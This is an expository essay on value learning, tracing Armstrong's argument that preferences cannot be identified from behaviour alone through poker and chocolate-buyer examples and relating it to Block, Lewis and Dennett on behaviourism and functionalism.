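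The second part of *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* looks for a better reason in how the agent models itself. Suppose the agent predicts its own future prices and leaves the anchor out of the prediction. The prediction is wrong, since the anchor will affect the price, but it may show what the agent thinks its prices ought to depend on. Armstrong proposes that an agent's reward is the reward it models itself as having. The case is more persuasive in an extended version, where the agent can prevent its future self from seeing the anchor. The agent does this exactly when it knows about the anchor's effect, so it is natural to say that it is fighting a bias.

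This rule works better than α for the buyer who is ashamed of a prejudice, because the shame is part of the buyer's self-model. It is still an assumption, since an observer could always say the agent has a separate taste for blocking numbers. Self-models also change. A reader gave the example of a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing their mind about whether it gives them what they really want, although the experience stays the same. Introspection, argument or a brain scan might each change their mind again, and they may never know when they have finished working it out. The reader suspected that there may be no fact about whether some drives are values or biases. Armstrong agreed that the question is indeterminate in principle, but thought that we can make some good judgements in practice.

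## A poker player who may want to win or to lose

The films make clear what each chocolate buyer knows. More often, an observer has to guess both what someone believes and what they want, and a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other. Armstrong illustrates this with Xavier O'Rourke's example of a hand of poker.

Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Alice has four tens. Bob can beat her with only one combination of two private cards, which would give him a straight flush. He has played the whole hand very confidently and has just raised. Alice has no money left to raise again, so she can either call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the pot).

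She may conclude that she is almost certainly ahead because Bob is very unlikely to have one particular pair, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he has it. She may also want either to win money or to take Bob home. In the second case, she thinks a big win will put him in the mood, so she wants to lose as much to him as she can.

| | Alice thinks she has the better hand | Alice thinks Bob has the straight flush |
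|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | call | fold |
| Alice wants Bob | fold | call |

If Alice calls, she either wants money and expects to win, or wants Bob and expects to lose. Her call rules out two of the four combinations of belief and wish, but she could still hold either belief and either wish. This is a small-scale version of the no-free-lunch theorem, since Alice's beliefs are part of her planner. The difference is that in all four cases Alice chooses sensibly given her beliefs, rather than acting anti-rationally or on reflex.

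Suppose she calls and Bob turns over the straight flush. If she wanted to win money, she misjudged his cards, and a friend might tell her to pay more attention to how he plays. But she may have wanted to lose to Bob because she is attracted to him, in which case she read his hand correctly and the call served her purpose.

Asking Alice what she wants may not help, because people have good reasons to lie about both romance and poker. Admitting a desire can make it harder to fulfil, and explaining how you read your opponents loses you money. Watching the rest of the evening may not help either. If she mainly wants money, she might still go home with Bob as a consolation prize. If she wants Bob, she might have played hard to win earlier because she thought he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent more. One reader added that Alice may not know what she wants, and that if she ends up with Bob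 she may decide that she wanted him all along. Letting her raise would give the observer a third action to learn from, but the observer would also have to consider how she expects Bob to respond, and her motives might still be mixed.

### Alice as a program

Armstrong next writes Alice out as a short program, so that we can see everything inside her. It uses two rules of thumb. The first, h₁, estimates her chance of winning on the assumption that Bob's cards are random. The second, h₂, estimates it from how Bob behaves. The program averages them with a weight a between 0 and 1:

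P_win = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

Alice calls if P_win is above 0.5 and folds otherwise.

Alice can see seven cards, which leaves 990 possible pairs for Bob, and only one of them beats her. So h₁ is 989/990, or about 0.999. Suppose Bob's confidence brings h₂ down to 0.3. Alice ignores Bob's manner and calls if a is 1, but goes by his manner alone and folds if a is 0. She switches from folding to calling when a rises to about 0.29. On the natural reading, this Alice wants to win, and a determines what she believes about her chances. If we reverse the inequality, so that she calls when P_win is below 0.5, she seems to want to lose.

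| Alice calls if | a = 1 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| P_win > 0.5 | call | fold |
| P_win < 0.5 | fold | call |

Changing both the inequality and a leaves her action in this hand the same. The two programs that call would act differently in some other hands. The one with a = 1 calls when her cards are strong, however Bob behaves, while the one with a = 0 calls when Bob looks confident, whatever her cards are.

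It may seem that we can now read Alice's wish straight from the direction of the inequality. That works only if P_win really is an estimate of her chance of winning. There is little room for doubt about h₁, which rises as her cards improve relative to a random hand. But h₂ is just a number that depends on Bob's manner. To do its job it has to fall as Bob looks more confident. (Armstrong's description has it rising, which would make Alice call when Bob looks strong, so this seems to be a slip.)

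Now suppose that Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, who looks confident when his cards are weak. A low h₂ then means that she expects him to have a poor hand. With a = 0 and the original inequality she still folds, but she expects her hand to win, so she is trying to lose. The program is exactly the same, but changing our interpretation of h₂ has led us to conclude that Alice wants Bob rather than money.

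### What could give a part its meaning

Armstrong argues that if a program's internal workings are rich and detailed enough, and it deals successfully with the real world, only a few interpretations of its symbols will make sense. For example, an artificial neuron that responds to photographs of dogs, including ones unlike any in its training, is connected to dogs at least superficially. Armstrong therefore disagrees with some critics of AI, who have argued that the rules by which a program handles its symbols can never determine what the symbols mean.

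Either of two further facts about h₂ would give us good reason to say that it estimates Alice's chance of winning. It might learn, so that after Bob reveals a strong hand it gives a lower number the next time he behaves the same way, and after he reveals a weak one it gives a higher number. Or it might also take Alice's cards and the shared cards as inputs, and give a higher number when hers are better.

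Armstrong's second example is harder. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right cards. Four words remain on the table: Dolphin, New York, Comet and Lice. Bob wants Alice to pick Dolphin, so he says "Aquatic" and adds that the clue applies to one card. Alice's program has a map of how closely Bob associates words, and it picks the remaining word that the map places nearest to the clue. The map wrongly places New York nearest to "Aquatic", perhaps because New York is on the coast, so Alice picks New York.

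So far she seems to be trying to win with a poor idea of how Bob thinks. But suppose the map also learns, and every new clue moves it further from Bob's real associations. A programmer's label of "negative map of Bob" would then seem to fit better, and we might say that Alice is trying to lose. Armstrong answers by looking at what surrounds the map. It might be one component of a much larger model of Bob, which becomes active whenever Alice sees him and which she uses whenever she thinks about what he will do. If so, and if the component clearly works as a map of words in other contexts, we might be able to say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing.

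That verdict seems reasonable, but it overrides the kind of evidence that fixed the meaning of h₂, namely that h₂ learned in the right direction. A useless map would still find Dolphin about a quarter of the time by luck. A map that reliably does worse than luck must be responding to the right answers somehow to keep avoiding them. An Alice who wanted to lose would need a map like that. Someone has to decide whether the map's place in the larger model matters more than the direction in which it learns.

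### Black boxes, white boxes and labels

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong sorts what we can know about an agent into levels. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of its policy. *White-box* knowledge is knowledge of its algorithm, including its modules and how they connect. *Structured* or labelled white-box knowledge also includes what the modules do or mean, so we can label one "beliefs", another "preferences" and a third "action selector". A commenter compared these three to a program we can run but not read, source code with every name replaced by a random string, and source code with well-chosen names. People seem to have a mixture of black-box and labelled white-box knowledge of one another. We watch what others do and use theory of mind to label their inner states, for example inferring that someone who freezes on a stage is probably afraid.

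Complete access to one level gives complete knowledge of that level but not of the next. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because we can always add steps that do nothing. The alternatives can also look very different, as with matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two versions of quantum theory that physicists found to be equivalent. Engineers who model a system from its inputs and outputs generally choose whichever model suits their purpose. They may also choose a class of models in advance and use the data to select one. Preferring simple algorithms works well here too.

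It does not work for the step from an algorithm to its labels. If we require only that observations feed into both beliefs and preferences, and that these both feed into the action selector, then the beliefs and preferences modules have the same connections and we can swap their labels. We can also move the boundaries, shrinking both modules until they just pass their inputs on unchanged, and counting everything else as the action selector. That description is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where the sensible boundaries are. It is almost the same as the indifferent pair in the no-free-lunch theorem, whose planner ignores its reward. If we expand the preferences module instead, we get the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

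Even in Alice's tiny program, the same piece of code can be read as a preference or a belief. An engineer who read the code without its labels would see a weighted average and a rule to call if the result is below 0.5. Perhaps the average is her chance of winning and she wants to lose, in which case the direction of the inequality reflects her preference. Or perhaps she wants to win and believes that low numbers mean a strong position, in which case it reflects her belief.

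Armstrong proposes giving the labels more content. Preferences usually change much more slowly than beliefs, so observations should affect a module labelled "preferences" less, or at least later, than one labelled "beliefs". Sudden changes in what people want tend to come with personal crises. If the inequality in Alice's program flipped whenever Bob scratched his nose, we would be more inclined to call it a belief. Each such requirement rules out some absurd ways of labelling the code, but someone has to supply it, because observation can reveal only the unlabelled algorithm. A few requirements may be enough for a machine to learn the rest of human theory of mind. But beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled in the brain that even a great many examples can't separate them.

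Some commenters doubted that the labels were so hard to find. One pointed out that a hockey match is much easier to describe if we separate what the teams want from everything else about them. When the teams change ends for the second period, a description that includes their goals needs only one small correction, whereas a description of every player's movements has to be rewritten. Any intelligent observer might therefore arrive at the idea of preferences because it is useful. Armstrong answered that this separation is easy for humans because we have a theory of mind, that it may or may not be simple for an agent without one, and that the question needed empirical work. The example does count against the view that preferences are an arbitrary overlay on behaviour. But a description in which each team is trying to lose and always does the opposite of what it wants would need the same small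 correction, so the example does not show whether the teams want to win or to lose.

Another commenter asked what would happen if no part of the program corresponded to preferences. Onlookers might instead calculate an agent's preferences from many of its settings, using a formula that the agent does not contain. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and suggested that such a formula is also a labelled model, but one in the onlookers' heads. If so, even the programmer who wrote Alice might be unable to label any part of the program as her preferences.

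### An Alice who is not human

One hand of poker is very little evidence, and readers objected that Alice's wider behaviour would soon show whether she wanted to win or lose. We could see how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she tells her closest friends. We could also let her glimpse his cards, which would remove the doubt about her beliefs. If she folded after seeing that he had nothing, we would conclude that she wanted to lose.

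Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. The Alice who loves money (A_m) and the Alice who loves Bob (A_♡) act alike in the original hand but not in general, and people who knew them could easily tell them apart. According to Armstrong, that is because those people already assume a great deal about how humans work. For example, we expect someone in love to welcome flirtation and to be more honest with friends than with rivals. People's agreement about who is angry or too drunk to think straight suggests that they largely share such assumptions.

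Without those assumptions, two other agents are possible. A′_m wants love but acts exactly as A_m does in every situation, and A′_♡ wants money but always acts as A_♡ does. Armstrong calls both perfectly plausible agents that aren't human according to our models of what being human means.

Suppose, for example, that A′_m wants only Bob's love but has an unshakeable belief that whatever earns her the most money will win it, and that she must never admit this. When she glimpses weak cards in Bob's hand, she calls. When he flirts with her during a profitable game, she ignores him. She tells her friends that she plays for the money. If Bob tells her that her greed disgusts him, she takes it as a sign of progress. No test of her behaviour can reveal her real goal, because no evidence can change the belief that makes her act as if she wanted money. Human beliefs are rarely that rigid, so nobody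 would think of this explanation for a human player.

One criticism of Armstrong's theorem casts doubt on whether A′_m wants love. The critic compared a person's values to the files on a computer. Someone could simulate every particle in the machine without mentioning files, and one could adapt the theorem to "prove" that computers don't have any. Yet a rough definition of files, such as what you see in the file viewer, is still useful. Values might have an equally rough definition, as the things that a person's actions serve better than most other actions open to them would. By that definition, A′_m values money, and it is contradictory to say that Alice wants love but always acts for money.

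This is a coherent way to reject the example, but it is also a normative assumption that does not come from any observation of A′_m. If a surgeon could remove her false belief, she would stop chasing money at once, which counts against the assumption. Someone who gave her a fortune out of kindness would not have given her anything she wants for its own sake.

Emotion may look like a way round the problem. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong aims to recover the fragments of models in which people judge themselves and others, such as "he's being silly" or "I'm irrational around them". An observer might reach these fragments in several ways:

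- by examining the internal model directly
- by looking for regret and surprise, which suggest that events did not match what the model predicted
- by trusting certain statements, such as what a sober, relaxed person confides to an impersonal computer

Only direct examination can distinguish A_m from A′_m. Once we have specified which behaviour counts as regret and which circumstances make people honest, regret and statements are part of an agent's policy, so they are the same for algorithmically equivalent agents. A′_m will look just as crestfallen as A_m when she loses a large pot. We also draw on our own experience of being human to decide what counts as regret.

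### Three separate assumptions

When we conclude that an ordinary Alice wants money, we rely on at least three assumptions, and they can fail separately.

We assume that we have labelled the parts correctly, which in the poker program means that h₂ estimates the chance of winning. If Alice believes that Bob is a bluffer and we have missed this, we will infer the opposite of what she wants, even if our other assumptions are true.

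We also assume that certain parts express her reward. Even if we knew that one module predicts whether Bob will be pleased and another produces a pang of longing when he smiles, we would still need a rule for whether the longing counts as something Alice wants or as an impulse that interferes with what she wants. Armstrong made this kind of assumption about the chocolate buyers when he treated variables the modeller leaves out as irrelevant to reward.

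Finally, the *human-likeness assumption* is that the agent we are observing has the inner design we take humans to have, so its behaviour has the same causes as it would in a human. With an ordinary Alice, this lets us infer that she likes Bob from her laughing at his jokes, without examining her brain. An observer who had examined every part of her would already know her design and would not need the assumption, but hardly anyone who infers values has that knowledge.

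The human-likeness assumption needs its own support because the other two don't provide any. We can use them to interpret an agent once we know its parts, but not to find out which parts it has. Someone could label every human module correctly, have an excellent rule for which of them express reward, and still misjudge A′_m by assuming that she contained those modules. They could make the same mistake about H′, the chocolate buyer who pays the same prices as H for opposite reasons. Watching the agent more closely wouldn't test the assumption, since A′_m passes every behavioural test that A_m passes. We need other evidence, such as how the agent came to exist or what we find when we look inside it.

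We have a lot of evidence of this kind about other people, because we share ancestors with them and their brains are built much like ours. This similarity may also explain why people read one another so easily. In the comments on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, part of Rohin Shah's series, one reader suggested that we understand other people by simulating them on our own very similar brains, which acts as a strong unstated assumption. As evidence, the reader said that people have much more trouble working out the goals of someone whose brain is unusual. If that is right, the assumption is less reliable even for some humans.

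Another reader of the same essay questioned whether people can tell rational from anti-rational behaviour. If one business owner were maximising profit and another were "anti-optimising" for negative profit, this reader would not expect to be able to tell which was which, and would suspect that there was no real difference. Someone replied that the description of the second owner must be false, because people try to get what they want. They attributed this judgement to a strong prior belief, perhaps inborn, that often misleads us, as when we assume other people's minds are more like our own than they are.

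Veedrac, another of Armstrong's critics, felt that people are much closer to pursuing good things imperfectly than to pursuing bad things in reverse. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* attributes this intuition to the machinery for empathy that evolution gave us. Treating other humans this way is the easiest stance for us to take, and it gives decent predictions, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. For example, when people applied the same machinery to the weather, they came up with gods. Armstrong argues elsewhere that our abilities to read people's wishes and to predict their actions evolved together, so it is unsurprising that the first helps with the second. Good predictions therefore show that the two abilities fit each other. The same predictions would also hold for both A_m and A′_m.

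Our assumptions about humans' inner design may also be wrong. Researchers in value inference often replace ordinary theory of mind with a simpler model of a human. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges three common assumptions of such models: that people's behaviour approximately maximises expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. It proposes alternatives that allow for limited mental resources, values that people cannot measure on one scale, and preferences that people construct as they go along. An Alice who wants both money and Bob, but has no rate of exchange between them, would not fit anywhere in the poker example's table.

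The same difficulty arises when developers train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that any such method has to assume a model of how people form preferences, whether or not its designers say so, and that a poor model risks a poor estimate of what people want. They tested whether people can be influenced to express preferences in a way that better fits the chosen model. This would make a human-likeness assumption more accurate by changing how people behave, at least while they give feedback.

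*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) relies openly on a claim about human design. People care about far more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so a machine can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For instance, if Alice wants Bob to be happy and believes that winning would make him happy, we can infer that she wants him to win without seeing her play. This is plausible for people, but to apply it to another kind of agent, we would need a reason to think that its values are structured in the same way.

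### Are shared assumptions easier to find than preferences?

Armstrong often says that value learning is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Humans already make the assumptions needed to infer preferences, and different people make similar ones, so researchers don't have to derive them from first principles. According to the essay on non-human Alice, researchers "just need to extract" these assumptions, apply them, and then sort out the contradictions within human values. Armstrong expects this to be messy but possible.

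A critic in the comments asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer each other's values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong replied that someone who learns the method can apply it to any human, while learning one person's values reveals nothing about anyone else's. Armstrong also argued that the method is part of what defines human values, which do not exist in the world independently for us to discover. Researchers can, however, study how humans model one another's values, because that is a fact about the world.

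The critic granted that this might save computation but thought it was no easier conceptually, because one still has to start somewhere. People's judgements about each other can also be wrong. If I think you have one set of values but would conclude after long reflection that you have another, a machine that copies my present judgement will copy my mistake. The critic would reject any AI designed to act on such judgements merely because people's current models imply them. Another commenter suggested that the machine could extract a person's way of judging others and run it long enough to reach the conclusions the person would reach on reflection.

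Armstrong shared the fear of locking in today's judgements and described a two-stage plan. Researchers would first find the components of preferences in the human brain, which Armstrong calls *proto-preferences*, and then combine them in a way that respects people's preferences about their own preferences. The critic thought this sounded reasonable but said it could not start, because an observer cannot identify proto-preferences any more than preferences. The methods people use to infer them are no easier to identify, so learning the methods first would not help.

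Armstrong conceded the main point, that extracting assumptions is no easier than extracting proto-preferences, and called the sentence about extracting assumptions "somewhat poorly phrased". Armstrong maintained only that extracting proto-preferences is not impossible. The critic replied that Armstrong had co-written the proof that preferences are unidentifiable, that the proof applied here word for word, and that nobody had said what a proto-preference was.

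Armstrong then defined proto-preferences. People often build partial models of real or imagined situations and mark some actions or outcomes in them as better or worse than others. A proto-preference is such a model together with its mark. The theorem does not apply in the same way, because this definition refers to what happens inside a person, and two people who behave identically can have different models. The definition does require the normative assumption that what people mark as better is, after some reconciling, what they really prefer.

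The critic called this usefully specific, then listed the remaining problems. Alice's models describe her own surroundings, and a machine somewhere else needs different ones. If she is wrong about engineering, a machine that copies her models will repeat her mistakes. The machine may also consider far more options than she would, and her models may be unreliable for the strange ones. Her models depend on her senses, tools and social setting, which the machine would replace. The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't find such models in a brain within ten years. Someone would still have to identify which models hold Alice's own preferences, because when she imagines what Bob wants, her brain contains a model whose marks for better and worse reflect his preferences, not hers.

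Armstrong answered the worries about copying her outlook with an example, the belief that one should help a drowning person if it is easy. The terms in this belief are vague labels for complicated categories, which have clear central cases and blurred edges. A machine that understood the categories could treat the preference as strong in the central cases and weaker towards the edges, and could save the person in ways the believer had never heard of. Armstrong admitted to having been a bit glib about neuroscience, and placed the idea for now near "science fiction superpowers". The definition might still be useful sooner, by showing when to distrust easier methods such as asking people, for example when they are likely to lie.

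I think the critic won the argument about difficulty. Once Armstrong had accepted that the shared assumptions are no easier to extract, "doable in practice" depended on a definition of proto-preferences and on methods of brain research that did not yet exist. But the definition answered the objection that the theorem ruled the project out, because the theorem is about behaviour and the definition is not. The critic ended by saying that this seemed the most promising approach to value learning.

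Another commenter raised a problem that would remain even if the brain research succeeded. If people understand one another by simulation, the assumption in their heads may be little more than "humans are humans". A researcher who extracted it would have a way to interpret Alice that consists largely of having a human brain, and would use it to conclude that A′_m loves money.

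## The Martian and the lookup table: whether inner design matters for having preferences

Alice can want love while always acting as if she wanted money only if wanting something is more than behaving in certain ways. If identical behaviour guaranteed identical mental states, two agents with the same policy would want the same things, and we could never call one of them biased and the other not. Philosophers of mind were debating whether it does long before anyone tried to build machines that infer preferences. They mostly discuss pain and intelligence, but many of their arguments also apply to preferences.

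*Logical behaviourists* accept that guarantee. They hold that to call someone thirsty or in pain is to describe how that person would behave in various circumstances. Gilbert Ryle, who defended a view of this kind in 1949, compared mental states to brittleness. In his view, a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behavior*, explains that behaviourists agreed with dualists that events in the brain are no part of what we mean by "pain", and with materialists that the word does not refer to an immaterial mind.

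In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block reviews the standard objections to behaviourist accounts of pain, belief and desire, which he considers decisive. Suppose that wanting an ice cream is being disposed to take one when offered. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that people who want ice cream will take it only if they believe it is ice cream and have no stronger conflicting wish, such as to avoid owing anyone a favour. We therefore can't define a wish by behaviour without mentioning beliefs and other wishes. Different combinations of beliefs and wishes can also produce the same behaviour, as Alice's call showed. Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and we can also imagine people who feel no pain but always act as if they did.

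### A machine that looks up its replies

Intelligence is a harder case, because a system would seem to need intelligence to fake it perfectly. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. The best behaviourist definition Block can find is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person who can't reply still has this capacity, and so does a bright person who is playing dumb.

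Block then describes a machine that meets the definition without thinking:

1. Programmers list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite.
2. They keep only the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
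4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Even if a cosmic accident had produced the machine, without any programmers, Block would deny that it thinks, because it only searches a list.

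Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*. On this view, at least one kind of processing, looking everything up, does not amount to thought, but a thinker need not work as humans do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds differ from ours as if engineers had made a series of different design choices. One design might reason directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that such Martians are intelligent.

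The obvious objection to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. Block uses a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that behaviourists were defining intelligence, and a definition fails if even one exception is possible, however impractical. This is a good reply to anyone offering a definition, but it does not refute the weaker claim that, in a universe like ours, anything that converses this well must be doing more than looking up replies.

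Daniel Dennett, who responded to an early version of the paper in 1978, proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block replied that Dennett was conceding the argument by making intelligence depend on what happens inside the thinker. The definition also faces a dilemma. If a thinker must avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, because our brains may only postpone it. If postponing it long enough is sufficient, a smaller version of the lookup machine might qualify, perhaps one with a limited vocabulary and some tricks for changing the subject.

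Others may accept that the machine thinks, on the principle that inner differences that never affect behaviour are irrelevant. Block reports that defenders of functionalism often apply this principle to a person whose head contains a crew of tiny operators. They say that if their best friend turned out to be like that, they would not conclude that he lacked intelligence. Block answers the charge that he is merely changing the meaning of "intelligent" with the story of Jones, who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only relays each one's moves to the other. The story shows that a performance can mislead us about intelligence, but it doesn't fully answer those who would accept the machine, because no conversation within the hour would expose the machine, while Jones would be exposed as soon as he had to play one grandmaster alone.

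*Behaviorism and psychologism* instead argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, the machine and a thinking person do not behave identically after all. The machine's time limit does not clearly separate them. Its programmers have to know how long the conversation will last, but Block points out that people also stop replying eventually, because they die, and that programmers could in principle prepare the machine for a conversation as long as a human life.

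The machine resembles the planner in the no-free-lunch proof that returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. When the machine prints Aunt Bertha's request for tea, nothing inside it wants tea, so the request can't be a mistake about what it wants. Bertha herself may love tea, or may ask for it by mistake. If Block is right, we can therefore look inside two agents that behave identically and find that one has no preferences. This doesn't help us judge the chocolate buyers H and H′, since neither works by looking up its prices.

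### States defined by what they do

*Functionalism* keeps part of behaviourism but treats mental states as inner states. *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) describes an early theory close to functionalism, which the Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong (not the Armstrong who devised the chocolate buyers) published in 1968. On this theory, we identify these inner states by their causal role, especially as causes of behaviour, and science can then find out which brain states play that role.

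David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, gives a recipe for such definitions. It starts from *folk psychology*, our shared and mostly unspoken understanding of how people work. Folk psychology associates each mental state with a typical role, which covers what brings the state about, how it interacts with other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, for instance, typically results from injury, makes it hard to attend to anything else, and leads to wincing. We can then reason as follows:

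- Pain is the state that typically occupies the pain role (by analysis).
- Brain state P is the state that typically occupies the pain role (by science).
- So pain is brain state P.

The argument works for any mental state that has a role. Because the roles mention other mental states, Lewis defines all the states together. The definitions do not specify what the states are made of, and Lewis allows that in another being they might be patterns of charge on a silicon chip or the jangling of a huge number of beer cans.

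To attribute mental states to an agent, a behaviourist needs to know only how it would act in each situation, while a functionalist also needs to know which inner states would make it act that way. Block writes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that the two schools "need not be far apart in spirit", because functionalists still define mental states by their relations to inputs, outputs and one another. But the difference matters for the lookup machine, which has stored strings and a search procedure but no states that interact as beliefs and wishes do. A functionalist can therefore deny that the machine thinks and still accept that the friend with tiny operators in his head does, because his inner states have the right roles. This means the friend's defenders didn't need to claim that only behaviour matters.

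### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis tested this approach in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) with two imaginary beings. One is a madman who has the brain state that is pain in other humans. According to Closer to Truth's *Lewis's Analytic Functionalism and Causal Role Identity Theory*, exercise causes this state in him, and it helps him concentrate without making him want to avoid anything. The other is a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but consists of cavities inflating in its feet. Lewis wanted to allow that both are in pain, but the Martian isn't if pain is simply a certain human brain state, and the madman isn't if pain is whatever state has the usual causes and effects of pain in the individual.

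Lewis solved this by defining pain relative to a population. A state is pain for a population if it has the causes and effects of pain in nearly all members who are in it. An individual is in pain if it is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because his state has those causes and effects in other humans, and the Martian is in pain because foot inflation has them in Martians.

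A great deal therefore depends on which population we choose. Lewis gave four reasons for choosing a population: it is the human one, since "pain" is our word; the individual belongs to it; the individual is not exceptional in it; and it is a natural kind, such as a species. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, counts how many of these apply to each candidate population. A mad Martian is one whose feet inflate from the wrong causes and with the wrong effects.

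| Individual | Candidate population | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Martian | Martians | membership, being typical, natural kind |
| | humans | human, natural kind |
| Madman | humans | human, membership, natural kind |
| | mad humans | membership, being typical |
| Mad Martian | Martians | membership, natural kind |
| | humans | human, natural kind |
| | mad Martians | membership, being typical |

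Lewis's account gives the intended answer for the ordinary Martian and the madman, but it produces a three-way tie for the mad Martian. Alward considers breaking the tie by giving less weight to being human and being typical, but we would still have to decide which of those two should count for more. Suppose humans belong to a larger natural group in which the madman's odd wiring is normal. To compare him with humans rather than with that group, we have to give being human more weight than being typical. An intelligent robot requires the opposite ranking, because robots of the same design are not a natural kind, and we can compare the robot with them rather than with us only if being typical counts for more. Alward concludes that the account may be beyond repair.

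Eric Schwitzgebel draws a stranger consequence from Lewis's account in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). Suppose a madman is in a state that is pain in most people but plays the role of hunger in him. On Lewis's account, he is in pain. If he killed everyone who wasn't mad, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would turn into hunger without any change in his own body. Lewis can't say that only the label changes, because he insists in his 1980 essay that for a state to be pain and for it to feel painful are the same thing. One commenter suggested that dead people could still count as part of the population. Schwitzgebel replied that pain would then depend on distant history, even if that history had left no trace in the brain. He thinks materialists have only bizarre options: to deny mad pain, to deny Martian pain, or to accept that what someone feels depends on facts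 outside them.

### Calling one odd agent biased

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends the madman's lesson to beliefs and desires. Suppose a certain state of a mass-produced calculator means that a particular number is in register 17, but in one defective calculator that state has different effects. If we looked only at that calculator, we would have no reason to interpret the state this way. Lewis thinks we would still be right to say that the number is in register 17 and that the calculator is faulty. Similarly, Karl may want fame even if we would never attribute that desire to him when considering him alone, because on the best interpretation of humans in general, anyone in his state wants fame.

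Suppose that a brain state S leads nearly all humans to take chocolate when it is offered, and that S is the desire for chocolate. But S makes Karl push the plate away. If we interpret Karl by himself, he dislikes chocolate and is right to refuse it. If we interpret him as a human, he wants chocolate, but a fault in his planner makes him refuse it. Imagine an exact duplicate of Karl on a planet where S makes everybody push the plate away. The duplicate dislikes chocolate and makes no mistake. So Lewis's account allows different verdicts about bias for two physically identical beings.

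Not every unusual taste is an error. Another man might refuse chocolate because he is in the same internal state that other humans are in when they dislike something, and then he does dislike it. He and Karl could behave identically, and we would have to examine their brains to tell which of them was acting against his own wishes.

The verdict on Karl also depends on which kind he belongs to. He is human, but he may also belong to a small group of people whose brains all work this way, in which he is normal. Lewis accepts that there may be no definite answer. We could then attribute to Karl only what all the eligible interpretations have in common or, more daringly, everything that any of them includes. Under the first option, we would not say whether Karl wants chocolate, so we could not say whether refusing it was a mistake. Lewis even allows that humans might differ so much that Karl's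 kind contains only himself and other possible versions of him.

Comparing someone with others of their kind does little to identify errors that nearly everyone makes. If almost all humans anchor, a shopper who anchors is not exceptional. To call anchoring a bias, we would have to argue that the best interpretation of humans includes a wish to pay what things are worth and a common failure to do so. Whether that is the best interpretation depends on the principles we use to choose one, such as charity, which favours making people's beliefs and wishes reasonable.

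### Wishes as patterns in behaviour

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) starts from the way we predict one another, which is to treat the other person as a rational agent. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, and we can take it towards things other than people. We work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. People's most basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We begin by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations as the evidence requires.

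Dennett claims that anything we can reliably predict in this way, and in enough detail, really has beliefs and wishes. On his view, for a system to believe something is simply for that belief to be part of the best, most predictive interpretation of the system. Almost anything fits some interpretation. We could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but we would learn nothing new about what the lectern will do, so we have no reason to take the stance towards it.

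Dennett argues that we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact, so wishes do not depend on the observer. He imagines Martian physicists who watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. If they did not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would have missed a real pattern.

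If two agents have the same policy, any interpretation predicts one as well as it predicts the other. In Dennett's view, they therefore share all their beliefs and wishes, which contradicts Armstrong's differing verdicts on H and H′. Following Dennett's rules, we would probably say that both buyers like nuts and that the wheel misleads both, since matching one's price to a random number is not something an agent ought to want.

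Predictive success alone is not enough to reach that conclusion, because the anti-rational reading of the tea drinker predicts her behaviour equally well. Dennett excludes that reading by assuming rationality from the start, which is a normative assumption. He thinks there is a practically negligible chance that radically different interpretations of a human being would be equally good, and he cites John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, in which a longer coded text makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both fit. But observing more behaviour would not rule out the anti-rational reading.

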